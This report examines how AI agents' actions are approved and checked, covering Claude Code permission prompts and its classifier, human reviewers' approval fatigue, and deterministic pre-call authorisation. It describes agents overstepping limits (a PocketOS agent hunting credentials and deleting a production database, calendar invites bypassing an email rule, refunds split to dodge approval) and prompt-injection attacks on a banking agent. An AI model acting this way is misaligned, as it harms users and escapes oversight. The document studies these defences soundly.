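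The regulation is stricter elsewhere. Banks may skip authentication for a series of payments only if the amount and the payee stay the same. They may skip it for small payments only up to 30 euros each, and the total or number of those payments is also capped. Osborne Clarke recommends similar limits for agents and a requirement to check with the customer in unusual cases. It expects disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the specific payee, amount and timing. If Maria complained about the pillar, the payment company could produce her signed conditions, but it couldn't show that she had approved those seats.

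## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Maria approves a few payments a week, but a developer who works with a coding agent may get dozens or even hundreds of requests a day, each showing the exact command the agent wants to run. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a good test of whether people can review that many, because the company has published how often users approve requests and an experiment on what reviewers miss. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions, so a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user.

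### What a prompt shows

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation has a description, "Run the test suite", above the command, `npm test`. The user can say yes, say yes and not be asked again about commands that start with `npm test`, switch to auto mode, or say no.

The prompt shows the exact action but not its conditions, such as whether the tests write to a live database. The agent also writes the description of the action. Auto mode withholds such descriptions from the model that reviews actions, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, but a human reviewer still reads them.

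How long an approval lasts depends on the action, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a version of the documentation from May 2026.

| Action | Needs approval | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | No | Not applicable |
| Running a shell command | Yes | Permanently, for that command in that project |
| Editing a file | Yes | Until the session ends |

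Users can also write rules in advance to allow an action, require a prompt or forbid the action. If several rules match, a forbid rule overrides a prompt rule, and a prompt rule overrides an allow rule. The rule `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read a project's history without asking, while `Bash(git *)` lets it run every git command, including those that discard work. Claude Code enforces these rules outside the model, unlike the written instruction at PocketOS. But an allow rule, like Maria's open mandate, approves actions before anyone has seen them.

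### Approving almost everything

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. It is more informative to compare commands with Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, 39 percent of which users reject. Some of that gap must exist because people have more reason to change a plan than a routine command. But the gap also fits a later study of Claude Code sessions, in which Anthropic found that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, which are the kind that permission prompts cover.

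Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow programs such as Python to run with any input, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, it was 70 percent, compared with 43 percent among the others. This may be because heavier users hear of more incidents, although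 the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

### A second model as reviewer

Auto mode lets file reads and most edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, since the user can inspect and reverse edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs.

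The classifier works in two steps. A quick filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model then reasons at length about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

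Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

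The second step removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate matters most because it comes from actions that really happened, but it is based on only about nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

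In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), but that request didn't mention a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. An approval tied to one exact action would prevent this mistake.

Anthropic says auto mode should block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens. The agent at PocketOS, which ran in Cursor and not Claude Code, did much the same before it deleted the database. According to Anthropic's documentation, the current default rules also block an agent from deleting a stored resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name. Auto mode might not have stopped the PocketOS agent from finding the token, since ordinary file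 reads skip the classifier, but the classifier would have checked the request to delete the volume.

### Paid testers against the classifier

Anthropic compared the classifier with people in an experiment before it changed the default. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed.

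The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live database might refuse more of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also chose the commands, and it benefits when agents run longer without interruption. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't easily explain that drop, though, because the stakes never changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this effect, known as approval fatigue, a core vulnerability.

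Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is reasonable only if they review much more carefully than the testers did.

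### How many actions involve a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured oversight beyond the company's own product by sampling 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies run their agents. Claude classified each call from its context. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

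The 73 percent figure for human involvement is an upper bound because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none but was nearly always right when it found none. The figure also doesn't show that anyone approved a particular call, since a person may only have set the task. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, which are harder to follow. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8 percent of the sample, but that is about 8,000 actions. Anthropic couldn't tell which of them affected live systems and which were tests.

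In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching can work when the agent takes 20 minutes to write code, but it wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where one request deleted the volume.

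### What reviewers miss when they do look

People miss errors even when reviewing is their main job, so fatigue isn't the only problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each did six Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the visible checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

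A visible failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it suggests that someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands may miss a harmful one.

Plans have the same problem, even though users reject so many of them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 participants supervised agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Involving people helped when the plan was good, but plans that only seemed plausible easily misled them into trusting the agent. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) observed eight people over 40 trials. In five trials, they overlooked an existing error because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself later.

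How a system presents the work makes some difference. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. An improved interface based on the list helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. With it, people who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

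*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to everyday permission prompts. Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How the agent got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
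|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and asked about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules applied | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In the group with the reviewing model, seven of every ten prompts concerned an unrequested action, yet people blocked no more of these actions than those who saw all 18 prompts. So fewer prompts don't automatically make people more critical. Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes, though, since someone offered travel insurance for $12 may decide to buy it with their own money.

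### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose a coding agent sends a reviewer 10,000 permission prompts, ten of them for harmful actions. If the reviewer spends ten seconds on each prompt and catches half of the harmful actions, the review takes almost 28 hours and stops five of them, while the other five run.

Now suppose a filter lets most actions run without approval and sends 200 to the reviewer, including nine of the ten harmful ones. The reviewer can spend a minute on each and finish in under three and a half hours. How many of the nine the reviewer catches depends on how well they can judge an action in a minute.

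| Arrangement | Prompts | Harmful actions the reviewer sees | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Ask about everything, with the catch rate of Anthropic's testers | 10,000 | 10 | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Filter first, with no better review | 200 | 9 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Filter first, with clearer prompts and more time | 200 | 9 | 8 in 9 | 2 |

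If the reviewer doesn't catch a larger share than before, the filter saves time but makes the outcome slightly worse, because its miss adds to the reviewer's. To break even, the reviewer has to catch five of the nine, or about 56 percent. If the filter missed 17 percent, as Anthropic's classifier did on its 52 real cases, the reviewer would need to catch about 60 percent of the rest.

The company could also block all 200 flagged actions. Only one harmful action would then run, but 191 harmless ones would be blocked. When the filter is good, the reviewer's main job is to release useful work, and each release could let a harmful action through.

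*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument by simulating a reviewer who tires. It argues that a system that sends 500 approval requests a day may be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer can approve a dangerous request out of habit. This is a simulation, not a study of people, but Anthropic's figures on session length are consistent with it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

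OpenAI advises companies to show the approver an action's effect, the resource it affects and its destination, not just the name of a tool. For the deletion at PocketOS, a prompt with only the API call would have shown `volumeDelete` and an arbitrary identifier. A better one would read:

- Effect: permanently delete a disk and all the data on it
- Affected resource: the live database that holds customers' bookings
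- Destination: PocketOS's production account at Railway

A program should supply these facts. If the agent writes them, the prompt will include any mistakes the agent makes, such as the PocketOS agent's guess about staging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that a human in the loop only helps if that person can independently see what is happening.

Claude Code already does some of this, partly to inform the classifier. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, it first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Some evidence suggests that concrete material also helps people. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though these developers may simply be more careful.

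Clearly worded prompts don't always stop people from allowing actions they didn't request. The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but people who decided on each action individually still allowed 40 percent of the unrequested ones. A good description lets someone recognise that an action would delete a live database, but they may still allow it if it seems useful.

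### Asking often or asking rarely

Arguments for permission prompts often start with the classifier's misses. Most of these concerned what the user had agreed to, and the user is a better source on that than any model. A prompt can also catch harm that the classifier's designers never thought of, and a person's approval shows investigators who allowed the action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

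However, people who face too many prompts turn them off, and then nobody reviews the dangerous requests either. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic and Amazon both have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's experiment and the number of users who skip the prompts support it.

It seems better to ask for permission rarely, provided that a program enforces when to ask. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API sample, asking only about those would reduce 10,000 prompts to about 80. A company would also have to require permission for actions that can do harm without changing anything, such as reading customers' private data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends making important actions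 easier to review without constant interruptions. For the few actions that could do the most damage, a second reviewer may also be worthwhile, as at Amazon.

In Claude Code, a rule that requires a prompt still applies in auto mode, so a team can let the classifier handle routine commands but require a person's approval for a deployment. According to Anthropic's documentation, such rules match a command's text and can miss the same operation written another way. A fixed check before each tool call has to address this weakness.

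In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions generally start in auto mode, where a classifier approves individual actions, unless a setting prevents it. A company that never looks at the setting can therefore end up with this arrangement without anyone there choosing it. If the classifier then allows a harmful command, reviewers may be able to tell from the log that nobody was asked, but not who accepted the arrangement. Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation, so whoever controls the setting should record the decision and take responsibility for it.

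## A fixed check before each tool call

Claude Code's permission rules can miss a dangerous command because they compare text, and an agent can write the same command in many ways. A refund is easier to check because the agent has to send the payment service an order number, an amount and a card as separate fields. A program can compare each field with a limit or a list before any money moves. As with the kettle shop's 500-dollar block, people can test those comparisons without predicting what the agent will request.

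*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes such a check precisely enough to test. It presents a public specification, the Open Agent Passport, and the software that implements it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. Cloud providers sell similar checks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered all customers a check that runs outside the agent's code since March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026).

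### From a request to a decision

Uchibeke's check is a function with three inputs and two outputs:

`authorize(tool call, passport, policy) → (decision, log entry)`

The passport is the agent's credential, a signed record of who the agent is, which kinds of action it may take and within what limits. The policy contains the rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. The decision is to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person. The log entry records the agent, the tool, the parameters, the decision and the time, and carries a digital signature. The function works through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

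1. If the passport isn't active, deny.
2. If the passport doesn't include this kind of action, deny.
3. If no policy exists for this kind of action, deny.
4. If nobody has verified the agent's identity as thoroughly as the policy requires, deny.
5. If the call breaks any rule in the policy, such as a maximum amount, deny.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

The sixth step, approval, is only a yes-or-no setting in the passport, so it can't by itself express the kettle shop's rule that a supervisor decides on refunds between 100 and 500 dollars. It also comes after the limits, so a refund that exceeds them never reaches a person for review. In March, Uchibeke's software did not yet implement escalation, and companies had to build it themselves.

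In Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly*, an essay for engineers, an action goes to a human reviewer only when it exceeds the agent's limit. For example, an AI insurance agent may quote for properties worth up to £10 million. When it proposes a quote for a £15 million property, the check blocks the quote and sends it to a senior underwriter, who no longer has to review every £2 million property.

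### Five properties

Uchibeke requires the function to have five properties. Each depends on something that a company has to arrange or accept.

| Property | Requirement | What it depends on or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same inputs always give the same decision | The inputs must include everything that affects the decision |
| Completeness | Every valid input gets a decision | Malformed requests need an answer too |
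| Refusal on failure | An invalid passport or unavailable policy leads to a denial | A fault in the check stops legitimate work |
| No way around it | A tool call runs only after an "allow" | The software that runs the agent must call the check every time |
| A record of every decision | Each decision produces a signed log entry | The entry doesn't show what the payment service did next |

Policies contain only comparisons and membership tests, such as whether an amount exceeds a limit or a currency is on a list. They use no loops or models, so the function always finishes and returns the same result for the same input. However, the algorithm can't guarantee that every tool call goes through the check. Uchibeke acknowledges that this depends on the surrounding software.

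The function must refuse an expired passport, but the published algorithm checks only the passport's status, not the current time. Another program therefore has to change the status when the permission expires. If that program fails, the function will keep allowing refunds after the expiry date, even though each answer is correct for the inputs it received.

### An attack on a simulated bank

Uchibeke tested the check in a public competition in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. The competition produced 4,437 decisions across 1,151 sessions. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed payments to anyone and had high limits, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded, and most of the others failed because the model never requested a transfer. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

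This comparison shows that the check follows its policy, but not much more. On the hardest level the agent had no permission to pay anyone, so a program that refused every request would have scored just as well. Uchibeke later called that zero "structural rather than empirical".

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) followed in September with a fairer test, replaying 4,371 of the competition's attacks against 14 models with and without the check. On the three middle levels, the policy allowed payments only to some recipients.

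| Middle levels | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check let thousands of payments through, so it didn't reach zero by refusing everything. It denied 187 of the 25,640 transfer requests it received, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't on the list.

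Attackers caused 112 of the 140 forbidden payments with a message made to look like output from the bank's own verification tool confirming the recipient. The message worked on seven of the 14 models. It had no effect on the check, which compares the recipient in the actual request with the list and does not use the conversation.

The experiment included no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would block legitimate payments. Uchibeke designed and ran the experiment, but released the data and scoring code, so others can recompute the main counts.

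### Three links and three limits

A passport describes one agent, but agents often get their authority from other agents. Uchibeke's specification doesn't yet cover such chains. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a rule for them: an agent at the end of a chain may do only what every link in the chain has permission to do. If K₀, K₁ and K₂ are the sets of actions that three links may take, the last agent's authority is their intersection:

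K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂

Suppose a larger shop divides the work on complaints. The head of customer service may approve refunds of up to 1,000 dollars. She authorises a planning agent to approve up to 500 dollars, and the planning agent starts a refund agent with a limit of 200. The refund agent may issue a refund of 150 dollars because it is within all three limits. The check blocks a refund of 300 dollars because it exceeds the refund agent's limit, even though it is within the other two. The chain of authority leads back to the head of customer service, who authorised the work.

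Tallam also requires that no link pass on more than it holds when the chain is created. If every link meets this requirement, the last set is always the smallest and the intersection changes nothing. The intersection is useful when something has gone wrong earlier. For example, if a fault let the planning agent grant a limit of 800 dollars, the refund agent could still refund only 500.

Permissions in a chain also expire, and none can outlast the one it came from. If the planning agent's authority ends at 17:00, so does the refund agent's, at the latest. The check removes expired permissions before it computes the intersection, so it doesn't rely on another program to update a status. However, each link records what the delegator held at the moment of delegation. If the shop cuts the head of customer service's limit to 100 dollars at noon, the chain still contains 1,000 until the permission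 expires. (The section on permission for steps the agent adds itself deals with authority that changes during a task.)

Tallam tested an implementation of the rule on 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six links, and it computed the right set of permissions every time. The implementation also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more authority than a link held. Tallam calls this testing, not a proof, and the agents were simulated. But the rule is simple enough that 5,000 correct answers are good evidence that this part of the program works.

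### Tests for the refund agent

To test the larger shop's check, testers need a request that should succeed. Suppose a customer has paid 250 dollars by card for a coffee machine and has had no refund. At 15:00 the refund agent asks to return 80 dollars to the same card, and the check should allow it. Each test below changes one thing about that request.

| Test | Change | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
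| Just below the limit | The amount is 199.99 dollars | Allow |
| At the limit | The amount is 200 dollars | Allow |
| Just above the limit | The amount is 200.01 dollars | Deny |
| Expired permission | The time is 17:01 | Deny |
| Missing policy | Testers have removed the refund policy | Deny |
| Wrong customer | The card belongs to someone else | Deny |

Changing one thing at a time ensures that the check refuses for the right reason. If the coffee machine had cost 150 dollars, the check might refuse 200.01 dollars because that is more than the price, and the testers would learn nothing about the limit.

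The shop has to decide whether to allow a refund of exactly 200 dollars. A sample policy from AWS allows refunds below 200 dollars, and only for a user with the right role, so it would refuse this one. Uchibeke's sample refund policy denies amounts greater than the limit, so with a limit of 200 dollars it would allow the refund. A dollar hardly matters here, but the same ambiguity could matter a great deal in a rule that limits how many servers an agent may delete.

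On its own, Uchibeke's sample policy would fail the test for the wrong customer, because it requires an amount, a currency and a reason code but has no field for the customer or the card. The check would allow 80 dollars to go to a stranger and sign a record of having allowed it. To pass the test, the check needs the order number and the card, and has to look up in the shop's own records which card paid for the order. If the agent supplies both the card and the statement that it belongs to the customer, the check has no independent evidence that the statement is true.

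When the policy is missing, it is safest to refuse the call, and some products also refuse calls to unfamiliar tools. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps the policy on a separate machine from the agent, by default denies any tool the policy doesn't mention. The shop should also test a call to a tool that has no rule, since someone will eventually connect a new tool and forget to write one.

Besides reading the check's answer, testers should confirm with the payment service after each refusal that no money moved, and make sure the log contains the refusal with the correct reason. They should also use the agent's token to send a refund directly to the payment service. If the refund goes through, an agent can bypass the check even though the check itself works.

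Because the check is fast, testers can try many more cases than these. Tallam's implementation takes an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. At 15 microseconds, a program could test all 100,000 amounts from one cent to 1,000 dollars in about a second and a half. Uchibeke's online service takes a median of 53 milliseconds, so the same test would take about an hour and a half if the program sent one request at a time.

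### Google's refund demonstration

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent that Google published in August 2026 with checks and tests that anyone can run. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short program to calculate any restocking deduction, and records the refund in a database. In an example attack, a customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, and print the server's secret settings.

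The demonstration has three layers of protection. The agent signs each change to the database with its own key, and the database verifies the signature before saving the change. The agent's programs run in an isolated environment with no network access and a five-second limit. A gateway then uses fixed rules to inspect prompts, responses and database updates.

These layers protect against different kinds of harm. The signature shows if someone later changes a 149-dollar refund to 10,000 dollars in the database. It doesn't stop an agent that an attacker has tricked, because that agent would sign a 10,000-dollar refund like any other. Isolation keeps a malicious program from sending secrets to an attacker's server, but only the gateway limits the amount of a refund.

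Saboo and Dong include four tests of the gateway. It should block a response that contains a card token, a prompt that demands 10,000 dollars and an update that sets a refund to 10,000 dollars, and it should allow an update that sets a refund to 149 dollars. The published code passes all four, but its rules are weak:

- The rule for database updates only looks for the text "149.00". If the agent deducts a 15 percent restocking fee, the correct refund is 126.65 dollars, and the gateway blocks it.
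- The same rule allows a refund of 10000.00 dollars if the update mentions the order's total of 149.00 anywhere else.
- The prompt filter looks for a short list of phrases. The attack that opens the article is worded slightly differently from all of them, so it gets through.

This is a teaching example, and a real shop would look up the order's price. But it shows that code can pass four tests and still be wrong. The tests use nearly the same wording and amounts as the rules, so they confirm only that the code does what its developers had in mind. A test with a partial refund, which is part of this agent's normal work, would have exposed the problem.

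The demonstration also shows why it's better to check the action than the conversation. No list of phrases will cover every way to ask for 10,000 dollars, but a refund always has an amount, which a program can compare with the price of the order.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If a shop tests the model instead of checking each call, it can't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose testers send the refund agent 300 independent requests designed to trick it into exceeding its limit, and it never does. If the agent fails with probability p on each request, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.01, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

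At a rate of 1 percent, the agent would exceed its limit about 100 times in 10,000 such requests. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so testers would need about 3,000 trials in which the agent stays within its limit to bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, and 30,000 for 0.01 percent.

The trials also have to be independent, and attacks on agents often aren't. Uchibeke's 69,297 runs with the check came from only 790 sessions, because each attack ran on many models and one person often tried several versions of the same idea. Treating every run as independent would give an upper bound of 0.0043 percent on forbidden payments. Counting by session gives 0.38 percent, almost 90 times higher. Without the check, a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, so leaving it out would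 have made the models look about twice as safe.

A good test result applies only to the model and the kind of requests tested. When the provider updates the model, the shop has to repeat the tests. Five of the 14 models in Uchibeke's experiment made no forbidden payments, but a cleverer attacker might still succeed against them.

Repeating a test of the fixed check adds nothing, since a request for $200.01 gets the same answer every time. What remains uncertain is how the check handles requests that nobody has tried. Testers can reduce that uncertainty by reading the rule, which may be one line long, and by trying every amount, neither of which they can do with a language model. The test results also remain valid when the model changes, as long as the check, its policy and the records it consults stay the same.

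The shop still has to test the model, because the check can't tell whether a customer deserves a refund. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, recommends evaluating both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects it could still have caused. A refund agent that behaves perfectly for a month still fails the second part of that evaluation if it holds a token that can empty the shop's account.

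### What a correct check lets through

Uchibeke lists several ways such checks fail, including a wrong policy, overly broad permissions and a route to the tool that bypasses the check. These failures can happen even when the check itself works correctly.

If someone types a refund limit of 2,000 dollars instead of 200, the check will allow a refund of 1,900 dollars every time. Tests won't reveal the mistake if the same person takes the expected answers from the policy file, so someone else should base them on what the shop's managers decided. AWS lets customers describe a policy in ordinary language, and software converts the description into formal rules. This makes policies easier to write, but the person who wrote the description may be unable to read the rules.

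A correct policy can also give the wrong result if the facts it relies on are wrong. In Stack Overflow's insurance example, the agent reads the property's value from the documents, and the check compares that value with the limit. If the agent reads 15 million pounds as 1.5 million, the check allows the quote. As in the case of the wrong customer, the check should take the value from a source that the agent can't write to, if one exists.

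Version 1.0 of Uchibeke's specification checks each call separately, so it can't cap the total of many small refunds, though a draft of the next version keeps running totals. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the limits AWS added on sequences of actions and on the rate of requests.

Tallam considers an agent that replaces a large refund, which needs approval, with a series of small credits. Tallam proposes requiring approval for any action that gives a customer something of value, whichever tool carries it out. This stops the agent from avoiding the rule by switching tools. But a shop that wants small credits to go through without approval still needs a running total of them.

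An attacker can cause harm without exceeding any limit, for example by persuading the agent to refund 80 dollars for a kettle that works. In Uchibeke's experiment, all the requests came from attacks, and 25,370 runs with the check ended in a payment to a permitted recipient. The paper doesn't assess how many of those payments were legitimate, because a list of permitted recipients doesn't show whether a payment to one of them is justified.

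The most serious problem is a route around the check, because then it doesn't matter how good the check is. According to AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* evaluates every action that goes through its gateway, but that wouldn't cover a request like the one the agent at PocketOS sent directly to Railway. A company can close this route by giving the payment credentials only to the enforcement point, so that the agent can't pay without going through the check. *aiAuthZ* works this way and stores the policy, the keys and other secrets on a machine the agent can't access.

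The other route may be an ordinary tool. Tallam describes a company that requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends them an invitation with the details. Nobody had thought of the calendar as a way to send messages. A tester can find such gaps by choosing an effect, such as information leaving the company, and listing every tool that could produce it.

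### Refusals and silent faults

If the check refuses every call when it fails, an outage stops every agent that depends on it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who develop a commercial system of this kind, acknowledge this drawback in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. They still consider refusal worthwhile, because a check that lets everything through during a fault fails when the company most needs it. For refunds they are surely right, since a customer can wait an hour for 80 dollars. For an agent that shuts down overheating machines, blocking its calls could be more dangerous than letting them through unchecked, and the company would need a separate way to shut those machines down.

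A check can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a component meant to verify their signed records examined none for fifty days, and so found no errors, while its status showed that it was ready. The shop could catch a similar fault by regularly sending its live check a request that it must refuse, such as a refund of 200.01 dollars on a test account. If the refusal doesn't arrive, someone should stop the agent.

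### Which agent sent the request

Even a check that nobody can avoid doesn't establish what was running when the agent made its request. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an agent that emails a summary to another company. The agent proves its identity, the check allows the email, and the system signs a record of the decision. None of this shows which model chose to send the email, which versions of other software the agent used, or how the tools were described to the model. If an attacker had replaced one of those components the day before, these steps would all have looked the same.

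A model reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to use, so a changed description can change an agent's behaviour even though the agent's code stays the same. Suppose someone edits the description of the refund tool from "for damaged goods" to "for any complaint", and the agent starts refunding 150 dollars for late deliveries. Each refund is below the limit, goes to the right customer and has a valid signature in the log. An investigator who has only that log can't tell whether the model chose badly, someone changed the description or an attacker tampered with another component.

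Oswal and Cadeddu call this the supply chain question, and their product doesn't address it yet. They have separate tools that analyse an agent's components, and plan to have the check use the results before it allows an action. The shop could do a simple version now by recording the model version and a hash of the tool descriptions when it tests the agent, and making the check refuse requests if either has changed. This would catch the edited description, but it can't fully cover a model that another company hosts, because the shop sees only the name the provider reports and can't verify which model is running.

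## Permission for steps the agent adds itself

OpenAI's invoice agent adds a step nobody asked for when it tries to enter a new agreement to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription. It could still pass every check described so far.

A check on each call can miss this if it examines only the vendor and the amount, which look the same whether the payment settles an old debt or starts a new commitment. The vendor's email saying the subscription ends on Friday can't authorise the purchase, just as the customer's message about the kettle couldn't authorise a refund. Zhou and Zhang likewise separate information that may influence a decision from the authority to approve it.

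OpenAI advises companies to pause when a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, and to ask for a decision instead of quietly widening the agent's access. If someone approves the extra step, it prefers time-limited permission and wants the company to re-evaluate the task afterwards. To automate the pause, a program has to recognise that the agent has gone beyond its task.

### Checking the plan as well as the call

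*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes such a program. A subgoal is a smaller goal that an agent sets itself while working on its task. In the paper's simplest example, an agent has to diagnose a failed software release. It is allowed to select a version that nobody has reviewed, to record a review, and to send customers' traffic to the selected version. The agent may take each of these actions separately, but customers must never reach unreviewed software.

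A request to redirect traffic looks the same whether or not the review has happened, so a check that examines only the current call must allow it in both cases or refuse it in both. A check on the final result detects the missing review only once customers are using the unreviewed version.

Zhu and Wang therefore start from a root task contract, a structured description of the task that the responsible principal has approved. It lists the allowed sequences of actions, the states the system must never enter, the resources the agent may use, the duties it must fulfil and the conditions for finishing. If the agent wants to add a subgoal, replace part of its plan or delegate work, it must first submit the change in the same structured form. The checker ignores any explanation in ordinary language. Its central condition is:

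K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

L is the set of sequences that the task contract allows, including unfinished ones, and t is what the agent has done so far. Then t⁻¹L is the set of all ways to continue from t without leaving L. K_parent contains the continuations that the goal above the new step still allows, and K_new contains everything the new step could lead to.

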